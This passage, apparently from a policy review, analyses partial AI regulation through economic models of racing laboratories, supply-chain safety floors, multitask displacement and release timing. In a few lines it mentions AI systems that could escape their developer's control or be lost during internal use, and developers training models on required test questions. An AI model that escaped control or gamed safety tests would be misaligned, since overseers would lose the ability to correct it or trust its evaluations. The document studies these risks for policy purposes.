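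The laboratories can still race when the fit fails. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff period to 12 months, they race at the maximum of 95%. Below 11.8%, discounting and neglect of part of the danger are enough to push them past 50% without any contest.

### When the most advanced model sets the danger

Gan adds up the danger from each laboratory, so slowing any one of them reduces the total. That assumption favours partial rules. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger depends only on the most capable model. If one of two equal firms stops and the other keeps racing, the danger stays the same.

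The two firms can develop at any speed from zero to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the leading model stays within what safety can handle, and the danger grows the further the model moves beyond that point. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

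The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions then give three ranges for the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual, rising rate does.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
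|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; no stable outcome keeps both at the pace of safety |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Keep pace with safety; all-out racing is no longer stable |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead over a rival that races whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. A rule binding both firms would solve the problem because each could then expect the other to slow down. A rule binding only the leader works only if the rival plans to slow down once it catches up.

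Regulation can still be necessary when the hazard is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the danger to everyone else is large. A public rule could do the most good in that case, but that is also when it most needs to bind both firms, because either would gain by racing ahead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms use new models internally for a year before releasing them, one can race for a year before its rival finds out. If developing safely means working at half speed, the firm that races gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range, restraint can survive only if this delay is short enough. A law that made only one of the two firms reveal its internal models would let the other build a hidden lead.

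Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Such outcomes also exist when firms have little trust in each other's good sense. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make things worse before it helps, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

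### How dangerous unsafe work must be before rules help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar three-part answer using a simpler model of a race. Each developer is either careful or careless. Careless developers work s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whoever does best. The paper distinguishes fast races, in which the final prize matters most, from slow ones, in which income along the way matters most.

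In a fast race, two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they finish s times as fast and lose their gains to a setback with probability p. The careful pair therefore does better if s × (1 − p) is less than 1. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, this requires a setback probability above one third.

Individual developers face a different comparison, because a careless developer competing against a careful one takes the whole prize. On average across both kinds of opponent, being careful is the better choice only if 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p to be above 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, both developers would be better off careful but tend to become careless, so a rule can help. Above 0.78 they are careful anyway. Below 0.33 a rule holds back work that Han and colleagues count as beneficial. With more than two competitors, the upper limit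 of the range in which rules help is higher.

They conclude that in slow races developers are mostly careful without any rule, and can even be too careful when risk is fairly low. In that case, less monitoring would raise developers' welfare by letting them move faster.

The lower limit of 0.33 is too high for most questions about frontier AI because the model leaves out harm to outsiders. Setbacks fall on the careless developer or, in a variant, on the other racers, and welfare means the developers' average gain. If every setback also harmed outsiders nine times as much as it harmed the developer, the limit in the fast race would fall from 0.33 to about 0.03. Counting harm to outsiders also weakens the case for encouraging risk in slow races.

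### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that developers respond to rivals in a particular way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond. Each participant raced against one other and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

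The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those with 60%. A separate test of the players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The title's claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants' choices from the second round onwards. The firmest result is that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so (p = 0.002 in the fullest version of the analysis). There is weaker evidence that players made fewer unsafe choices when they were further ahead, as this result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The pattern applied when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, but the estimates point slightly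 the other way for players who had just chosen the unsafe option.

These results suggest that a rule binding only one developer would tend to make a previously careful rival more careful, which differs from the usual worry about races. If the rule makes the regulated developer behave safely, the rival has fewer unsafe moves to respond to, and if it also slows that developer down, the rival moves ahead. A rival that already cuts corners may keep doing so after it takes the lead. The regulated developer faces the pressure of falling behind, and although it cannot drop the safety work the law requires, it might cut back on work the law doesn't cover.

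Basing a law on this experiment would be unwise. The players risked only their own winnings, while a frontier developer can endanger people outside the race. The result is also exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, especially since the hypotheses registered in advance failed.

### When rivals become safer

The leakage calculation kept the exempt firm's harm per unit fixed, but a rule for one developer can also change how its rivals work. Suppose a law makes a large developer publish its tests for dangerous capabilities. A smaller developer can then adopt those tests without paying to develop them. In the first example, 20 points of business moving to the dangerous rival would raise total harm from 600 to 620. If copying the tests also cuts the rival's harm per unit from 8 to 7, the total falls to 550. The small improvement outweighs the leakage because it applies to all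 the rival's business, including the half of the market it already had.

Customers could also move to the regulated firm, which would make m negative. Some buyers may prefer a model if a certificate shows that it is safer. If 5 points of the market moved to the regulated firm in the same example, total harm would be 470, compared with 500 if nobody moved. Whether buyers will prefer the safer model depends on who suffers the harm. A travel agency has a reason to pay for accurate advice to its customers, but much less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons.

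*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates how safe behaviour might spread. It puts the developers from Han and colleagues' race in a network, where each competes with its neighbours and tends to copy those that do well. In some networks, a few developers have far more connections than the rest. The simulation then makes the best-connected developers always act safely, as a law for the largest firms might.

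In fast races where safety is best for the group, a small number of permanently safe developers leads many others to become safe. The effect is stronger in slow races, where one such developer in a thousand, placed at the best-connected point, is usually enough to make all the others safe. This is good when the risk is high, but when the risk is low it can stop worthwhile innovation.

The result depends heavily on how developers are connected. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that the extra safety from an unequal network almost disappears when every developer has the same number of connections, or when the model divides each developer's gains by its number of connections. Well-connected developers are influential in the model because they compete in many places, earn more in total, and so attract imitators. A handful of frontier laboratories that all compete with one another looks more like the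 equal network. The simulation therefore gives more support to the idea that small developers will copy large ones than that one leading laboratory will copy another.

### Would the lead pass to foreign rivals?

The most common objection to rules that bind only the leading domestic developers is that other firms will overtake them. These could be domestic firms below the regulatory threshold (where to set it is a separate problem) or foreign firms that the law does not reach. If foreign firms take the lead and are less careful, the country loses its position and the world is no safer.

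A Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU or New York falls under the same rules as an American one if it meets the same thresholds. These laws do less to constrain a developer that uses its best model only in its own country, or that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

How much a delay matters depends on how far the regulated developers are ahead of their rivals. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the smallest gap in that period at four months and the largest at 14. Its figures date from the start of 2026. A rule that delayed every American model by a year would use up more than the average lead. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents should take far less time.

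Gan's contest model gives a rough idea of the commercial stakes. Against a single rival, a seven-month head start gives the leader a 63% chance of the prize. A rule that shortens the lead by two months lowers the chance to 59%. If the contest were twice as decisive, the chance would fall from 74% to 68%. But Gan fitted how decisive the contest is to an assumed speed and did not measure it in a market. Someone who thinks the first developer to arrive wins the whole prize will care much more about losing two months.

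Gilad Abiri (2025) replies to the objection in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that leads in AI are too brief to justify a permanent loss of safety, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. He argues that deregulation weakens national security, because unsafe systems help a country's enemies and can escape the country's control, and that all countries end up in more danger when each deregulates to get ahead.

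If the lead over foreign rivals is small, there is less to gain from deregulation, but even a short delay could lose that lead. The argument about innovation supports rules that make safety work more predictable, but not rules meant to slow development. The security argument is stronger because it does not depend on what foreign rivals do. A domestic model that leaks or escapes control is dangerous whoever holds the lead, and some safety duties, such as California's on model theft, also protect the lead.

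The objection is strongest when danger depends only on the most advanced AI system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even then, a domestic leader can slow down without adding to the danger until a foreign rival catches up. If the leader pauses for seven months while safety research continues at half of full speed, it makes as much safety progress as it would in three and a half months at full speed. Once the rival catches up, it sets the pace, so the rule needs to bind the rival too before the lead runs out.

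Some of the firms concerned say they would accept such an extension. *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

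## Rules for model makers or for the firms that build on their models

The exempt firms in the previous section were rivals of the regulated firm, but an exempt firm can also be its supplier. Suppose a law requires a firm that builds a hospital chatbot to make sure it passes a safety test, but exempts the company that trained the underlying model. Both companies earn money from the chatbot and affect how safe it is, so each will adjust its safety work to what the other is required to do.

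In a formal model, Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule for the application firm alone can make the product less safe than no rule would. Tsoy models a similar supply chain but finds that such a rule never lowers safety.

### How the game works

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the regulator moves first and announces a safety floor for the model maker, the application firm, both or neither. The two firms then bargain over how to divide the revenue. The model maker brings the model to a safety level β₀. The application firm can then raise that level but not lower it, and the finished product has safety β₁. Finally, the firms sell the product and divide the revenue as agreed. Either firm can refuse to take part if it would lose money, in which case neither earns anything.

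Customers pay for safety in this game, so revenue is r × β₁. If the model maker's share is δ, the profits (the paper's "utilities") are:

Model maker: U_G = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

Application firm: U_D = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Cost rises with the square of the amount of work, so each further step costs more than the one before. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the revenue the work brings in.

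With no rule, the application firm adds the same amount of safety, (1 − δ) × r / (2 × c₁), whatever the model maker's own level, β₀. The model maker therefore knows that if it does less, the finished product will be less safe by the same amount and will bring in less money. This gives it a reason to invest, and it chooses δ × r / (2 × c₀).

### How a weak floor can lower safety

In the simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The table shows what the firms do under different floors.

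| Floor on model maker | Floor on application firm | Model maker's safety level | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
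| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the floor at 0.38, the rule changes nothing if the model maker keeps investing 0.25, because the product still reaches 0.50. But if the model maker does no safety work, the application firm now has to reach 0.38 by itself, whereas without the rule it would have stopped at 0.25. The model maker then collects half of 0.38, which is 0.19, and spends nothing on safety. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

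The rule lowers safety when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. With a floor below 0.375, half the revenue would be less than 0.1875 and the model maker would keep investing. A floor of 0.50 or more can't lower safety, because the product's safety was only 0.50 without one.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost functions, such a floor exists for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. The size of the danger depends on the split. In the example, the band runs only from 0.475 to 0.50 if the model maker gets 10% of the revenue, but it starts at about 0.30 if the model maker gets 80%.

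A "weak" floor here means one set a little below what the market already delivers. Such a floor is risky, while a very low one does no harm because nobody changes anything to meet it. A cautious legislature may well start with a weak floor if it decides to write current industry practice into law.

### What happens if the firms can renegotiate

The figures above assume that the firms split revenue equally whatever the regulator does. The problem is milder if they bargain after they learn of the rule, as in the March 2025 version of the paper. With a floor of 0.38, the model maker gains only 0.0025 by ending its safety work, while the application firm loses about 0.14. The firms can avoid this outcome by giving the model maker slightly less than 48% of the revenue. With a smaller share, the model maker does less safety work, so it saves less by stopping and prefers to continue, and safety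 stays at 0.50.

A floor can still backfire when firms bargain. The floor of 0.49 that Laufer and colleagues use in their proof lowers safety under each of the common bargaining rules they tried, though only from 0.50 to 0.49. In this example, the band of floors that backfire starts between 0.43 and 0.47 with bargaining, depending on the rule, instead of at 0.375 with a fixed split. Assuming a fixed split therefore overstates the possible loss of safety by a factor of about two or more for firms that can easily change their contracts.

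### Why both firms can gain from a stricter rule

The last row of the table has floors of 0.5 for the model maker and 1.0 for the application firm. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. This is the most the two firms can earn together, so why do they need a law to reach it?

Suppose they simply promise each other to invest that much, and the model maker keeps its word and reaches 0.5. The application firm has promised to add another 0.5, but because it gets only half the revenue from each step, it does better by stopping after 0.25, which earns it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The model maker is left with 0.125, less than it had at the start. It foresees this, so it does not invest 0.5 either.

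The two floors make the promises binding, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". They also prove more generally that, whenever both firms get some of the revenue, floors slightly above what each firm would do without a rule raise safety and both firms' profits. An enforceable contract that named the safety levels could have the same effect, so the argument for a law is stronger where firms can't easily write such a contract or check each other's compliance.

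They suggest that this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. A company could also want rules because they would burden its competitors, and a game with only one model maker can't show which motive is at work. The gain is also in profits, not in welfare as defined earlier. If unsafe products harm strangers, even a safety level of 1.0 may be too low.

A floor of 1.0 on the application firm alone reaches the same level of safety but leaves that firm with no profit. The model maker does just enough work to keep its customer in business. A floor on the model maker alone never lowers safety, but it can't raise safety as far. The model maker would lose money and withdraw if its floor were above about 0.68, so final safety can't exceed about 0.93.

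Adding a floor for the model maker doesn't always prevent backfiring. If that floor is 0.1, a floor between 0.395 and 0.50 on the application firm still lowers safety, but if it is 0.25, this harmful range disappears. A floor of 0.25 requires the model maker to do only what it was already doing, but prevents it from stopping when the law forces its customer to do more.

### Adding performance to the game

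In the fuller version of the game, each firm chooses how much to invest in safety and how much in performance, and customers pay for both. Laufer and colleagues solved this version for 105,651 combinations of floors, assuming an equal split and that neither kind of investment affected the cost of the other. They found one region where weak floors lowered safety and another where floors on both firms raised safety and both firms' profits.

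The firms then bargained in 49,686 simulated games with different floors and divisions of revenue. Depending on the bargaining rule, they maximized the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the smaller profit. Some floors backfired under all three rules.

The simulations use one convenient set of costs, but Laufer and colleagues also prove that some weak safety floor on the application firm backfires whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. That condition can hold whether safety work makes performance cheaper or somewhat more expensive. If safety work makes performance much more expensive, the firms may invest nothing in safety without a rule, so a floor would have no voluntary work to displace.

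A safety floor for only one firm can also change how the two firms divide work on safety and performance. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations, when only the application firm has a floor, the model maker works only on performance and leaves safety to its customer. If the costs of the two kinds of work interfere strongly, the application firm stops working on performance. When only the model maker has a floor, the roles reverse.

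### The published version and the headlines

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper on 20 July 2026, and the press covered it the next day. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer as saying that regulation can become a tool for the model maker "to offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist". The quotation describes the mechanism well, but the headline overstates the result. In the paper's game, a weak rule for the model maker alone does not backfire, and many weak rules for the application firm have no effect.

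PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* comes closer in describing the problem as regulation that is badly targeted or not strict enough. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says that the model does not measure any existing law. It also does not show whether governments should choose liability, audits, taxes or some other instrument. The frontier laws described earlier mostly require model makers to publish, report and follow their own frameworks, and none sets the kind of floor on application firms that backfires in the model.

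### A model in which the floor does not backfire

Tsoy considers one model maker that supplies several competing application firms, such as the travel agencies with chatbots mentioned earlier. An accident costs the application firm money through fines or a damaged reputation. The model maker first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

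Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it, and every additional unit costs the same. The benefit shrinks as the total grows, because each new batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the last. If the model maker does n units of work, this is worth n^ρ to each application firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training fits a particular firm's needs less well than its own data would. The application firm then adds

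k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is the firm's own target. The firm fills whatever gap the model maker has left, with or without a law. A floor below the target changes nothing, and a floor above it makes the product safer. Tsoy proves that such a floor never reduces the model maker's investment.

The model maker can still do too little work. Suppose there are ten firms with a target of 20 each, ρ is 0.5, a unit of work costs everyone 1, and the model maker charges a flat subscription that gives it half of any gain it creates. It chooses 6.25 units, which are worth 2.5 to each firm, and each firm adds the remaining 17.5. If the model maker did 25 units instead, they would be worth 5 to each firm. This would cost it another 18.75 and save the ten firms 25 in total. The model maker would get only 12.5 of that saving, so it doesn't do the extra work.

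The products are equally safe either way, since each firm reaches 20, but ten firms separately do work that the model maker could have done once, more cheaply. A floor of 25 on the model maker would fix this without raising final safety. A floor of 15 on the application firms would have no effect, while a floor of 30 would make each of them add 27.5.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads application firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. In a very competitive market, they may even invest more than would maximize "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the benefit to customers. A strict safety floor for these firms can then raise safety but lower market welfare. It can also make firms give up on AI, just as a strict floor for the model maker could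 make it leave the market.

### Why the two models disagree

According to Tsoy, regulation backfires in the earlier paper because that paper assumes squared costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

Laufer and colleagues' game and Tsoy's model differ partly in how an application firm responds to a less safe AI model. In the game, the firm adds the same amount of safety work as before, so if the model maker cuts back, the product gets worse and both firms lose revenue. A safety floor removes that penalty by forcing the application firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, an application firm that does some safety work of its own makes up the difference even without a floor, so a floor gives the model maker no new opportunity to cut back.

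The other difference is how the model maker gets paid, and it may matter more. Suppose that, in the example with squared costs and one application firm, the two firms instead negotiate a flat fee after the model maker has done its work. The fee is half of what remains of the product's revenue after the application firm's safety costs. With no rule, the model maker still invests 0.25. The application firm now keeps all the revenue from the further safety it adds, so it adds 0.5, and the product's safety reaches 0.75.

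Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.70. If the model maker does no safety work, its customer has to do all of it at a rising cost, which leaves less profit to divide and lowers the fee. The floor can't make cutting back more profitable, so the model maker stays at 0.25. No floor below 0.75 lowers safety. Changing the fee is enough to stop the floor from backfiring, even without competition or Tsoy's cost function.

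The reverse change can make a weak floor backfire again. Suppose application firms have Tsoy's costs but the model maker receives a share of revenue fixed in advance. Suppose also that the model maker has been doing all the safety work, to a level above the application firms' own target. If a floor slightly below that level then obliges those firms to do the work, the model maker might stop. Whether a weak floor backfires therefore depends largely on whether the model maker loses money when it passes safety work to application firms.

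Neither model shows what to do about catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it. In Laufer and colleagues' game, customers pay for safety, but few would pay for work that mainly protects strangers. A model maker may do such work to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but the game's profit formula does not include those motives.

Both models also assume that an application firm can do the safety work the model maker leaves undone. That is plausible for preventing rude answers or bad legal advice. But a travel agency probably couldn't test whether a model helps people make weapons, and might not be allowed the information it would need to do so.

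### What evidence could tell them apart

Both papers are theoretical and don't test their predictions on real firms. Researchers could settle some of the disagreement without waiting for a new law, because model makers often replace one version of a model with another. Suppose a new version gives more bad medical advice than the old one. If application firms behave as in Laufer and colleagues' game, their chatbots will become worse by about the same amount, whereas if they behave as in Tsoy's model, they will add filters and training until their products are roughly as safe as before. Researchers could give the same test questions to a sample of chatbots before and after the change, and ask the firms what they had spent on safety.

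Researchers could test more directly how model makers get paid by examining their contracts. A share of revenue agreed before anyone knows how safe the model will be fits the game in which weak floors backfire. A fee that customers negotiate after testing the model, and that falls if they have to do more safety work, fits Tsoy's account. But many customers may pay a standard price per token, the unit of text that a model processes. A standard price rewards the model maker's safety work only if that work lets it charge everyone more or sell more. Researchers would therefore need to study how safety affects prices and sales, as well as the wording of contracts.

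A new floor would be a useful test of the backfiring theory if it applied to one use, such as medical chatbots, at a level close to current practice. Researchers could compare a model maker's safety work on medical questions with its work on uses the law did not cover. A drop in the medical work alone would support the theory. But model makers would have to disclose enough for researchers to separate the two kinds of work. Some safety training also improves a model for every use, so the comparison could miss part of the effect.

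### Should governments regulate uses or models?

The debate over regulating uses or models is older than either paper. Those who favour regulating uses point out that the same model can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a medical screening tool, which raises worries about malpractice that a grammar checker doesn't. Application firms are also among the last to change a product before it reaches the public, so they may be the natural target for consumer protection rules.

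The opposing argument is that a model maker's decisions affect every product built on the model. Some problems, such as toxic or stereotyped output, appear across many uses, and it would be wasteful for thousands of small firms to correct them separately. Tsoy's example of duplicated work supports this argument, even though the weak floor does no harm in that example.

Laufer and colleagues' result adds a different objection to regulating uses alone, but the strength of that objection depends on how much of the market a law covers. Suppose a model maker sells the same model to everyone, and a floor applies to a tenth of its business. If every use has the same revenue and costs as in the first example, and the model maker's costs are scaled up to match its larger business, the backfiring band shrinks to between 0.4875 and 0.50. The model maker cuts its safety level only from 0.25 to 0.225,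 but the cut also lowers final safety from 0.50 to 0.475 in the nine tenths of the market that the law leaves out. A study of the regulated use alone would therefore miss most of the harm.

In the game, the remedy is to combine the rule for uses with a minimum safety standard that stops the model maker from doing less than it does now. California's frontier law requires large developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks, which may discourage cuts, but it does not set such a minimum because it does not forbid them.

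For the most severe risks, the argument for rules on model makers does not depend on either game. A thief can steal a model, or its developer can lose control of it during internal use, before any application firm is involved, so a rule on uses would come too late. Some proposals regulate the model maker as a whole company rather than each model, which changes where a threshold should fall.

Rules for model makers are not sufficient either. In both games, application firms can never make a model less safe, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that further training for performance can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open. If a clinic retrains a safe model and weakens its safeguards, only a rule that covers the clinic's product will address the problem.

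According to PYMNTS, US federal policymakers have concentrated on frontier models, and states more on uses such as employment, health care and insurance. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are exceptions, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would preempt much of what they require while leaving states free to regulate uses. If weak rules for uses do give model makers a reason to cut back on safety work, that arrangement would be safe only if the federal duties kept this work at or above its present level. The bill's reporting duties alone would not do that, but its requirement that outside assessors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough might, depending on how strict the assessors were.

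## Rules that cover some safety duties and leave others free

A law can bind every developer at both layers of the supply chain and still be partial if it covers only some of the work that makes a model safe. A legislature can require developers to run a standard test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to publish the results. Requiring a good search for dangers that nobody has thought of is much harder, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a search was thorough. If the same researchers do both jobs, a law about the test can also affect the search.

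### When required work displaces other work

Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates it with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the narrow skills tested in the exam.

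In the formal model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. Paying for a measured task makes the worker do more of it and, if the tasks compete for the worker's attention, less of everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when good measures exist for part of the job. The harder it is to measure the rest of the job, the weaker the incentive should be for the measured part.

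The argument requires the tasks to be substitutes in cost, meaning that doing more of one makes an extra unit of the other more expensive. Suppose a developer's costs are

½m² + ½u² + g × m × u

where m is the testing a law can check, u is other safety work, and g is the effect of each on the cost of the other. The two are substitutes if g is positive and complements if it is negative. The developer does other work until one more unit costs as much as the firm gains from it, for example through a better reputation. That unit costs u + g × m, so each extra unit of testing the law demands reduces the other work by g.

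Suppose also that before the law, the developer does 4 units of testing and 4 units of other work. Each unit of testing prevents 1 unit of harm, and each unit of other work prevents 3. The law then requires 6 units of testing.

| Case | g | Testing | Other work | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | Any | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
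| Complements | −0.5 | 6 | 5 | 21 |

When testing and other safety work are substitutes, the developer's costs rise from 24 to 31.5 and it prevents less harm than before. Substitution makes the law reduce safety only if g times the value of a unit of other work is greater than the value of a unit of testing. Here the product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a unit of testing is worth 1, so safety falls. If a unit of other work prevented only 1.5 units of harm, the product would be 0.75 with the same g, and the law would improve safety.

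Real safety duties could be either substitutes for unregulated safety work or complements to it. Staff who spend a month documenting tests can't spend that month on open-ended research, so many duties are probably substitutes in the short run. Over a few years a developer can hire more people, which brings g closer to zero. A duty to report incidents may be a complement, because the developer has to keep good records of what its models do, and researchers can use those records to find unfamiliar failures.

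A required test can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to a statewide exam. A developer could similarly train a model on the questions in a required test.

The fixed wage has no good equivalent in AI regulation. It makes sense if teachers will teach well without a bonus, but developers have reasons to do too little safety work of every kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more useful advice is to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise give open-ended safety research its own staff and budget, which compliance work could not draw on.

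They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by restricting the tasks that compete with it, and that this is most useful when the task itself is hard to measure. At an AI developer, safety work competes for researchers and chips mainly with the effort to make models more capable. Limiting that effort could therefore protect safety work that regulators don't know how to measure.

### More safety research without a limit on speed

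Most proposals for safety duties leave developers free to go as fast as they like. Gan's model of three racing laboratories, described earlier, gives some idea of the downside of that freedom. In the main version, each laboratory uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research. Gan also calculates what would happen if a rule required all three to use a higher share.

| Required safety share | Research share when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule on research |
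|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, while a common rule on research speed lowers it by 69 points with no extra safety spending.

This is partly because safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Devoting five times as much computing power to safety therefore makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

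The laboratories also respond by racing harder. With better safety knowledge, each month of delay removes less danger, while the reward for arriving early stays the same, so delay becomes less attractive. Gan's equations imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if the laboratories had kept their research share at 50%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of that reduction.

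Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more safety knowledge and the laboratories kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%.

Gan's model may exaggerate this response. At a 25% safety share, the laboratories put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers, because the model omits the revenue from serving customers. A real company would probably keep some computing power for customers because it needs that revenue. Gan notes that the same omission means a laboratory free to choose its safety share would move computing power from customers to safety without any rule. The model is therefore a better guide to how a larger safety share affects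 speed than to whether a law is needed to raise that share.

### Would the White House Accord slow the race?

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but doesn't limit how much computing power a company may use to make models more capable.

In the model, a racing laboratory therefore remains far less willing to wait another month than it would be under a common rule. Even if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the laboratory would want a cut in danger about seven times as large as under a common rule before accepting the delay. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change these incentives. Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word.

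These conclusions depend on how Gan represents audits. In the model, an audit can reduce danger only by making laboratories do more safety research or do it more productively. Each laboratory also chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't slow down after a bad result. In practice, an auditor might find a serious problem and the board committee might then delay the AI model. Gan acknowledges not measuring how well such oversight works. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may not learn whether boards ever act on them. Gan's result is a good reason to doubt that audits remove the reward for speed, but weaker evidence that they would never slow any laboratory down.

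In Gan's model, disclosure can slow the race only if it covers the findings that make models more capable. If every laboratory published these findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Late publication, secret research and foreign rivals would weaken this effect. A duty to reveal how much computing power goes to safety would not slow the race, because rivals would learn nothing they could use to catch up.

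### Combining a tax with a standard

A second rule might fill a gap left by the first. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, examines this possibility in a game between two firms that each decide when to release a model. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete.

Longer development makes a model better and safer, but the first firm to release takes a larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. The firms release too early because they ignore harm to others and because each wants to release before its rival. A tax equal to the harm a model causes makes firms account for that harm but doesn't remove the reward for being first. In the example, the tax moves the release date from 0.38 to 0.78, still well short of the best date for society, 2.64. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between no policy and the best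 outcome.

The preprint's result on standards shows that a minimum standard can reach the best outcome alone. This contradicts its introduction, which claims that only a tax and a standard together can. If the law bans release until a model is as good as it would be at time 2.64, neither firm can release earlier, and neither gains by waiting longer. A tax would help only if the regulator set the standard too low, for example at a level that firms could reach before time 0.78.

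The preprint's result that both firms release at time 0.38 without a policy is also doubtful. Its formulas imply that if one firm releases then, the other would earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and only 0.15 by releasing at the same time. If the second firm waits, welfare without a policy is higher than Qi reports, but the tax still closes about 54% of the gap.

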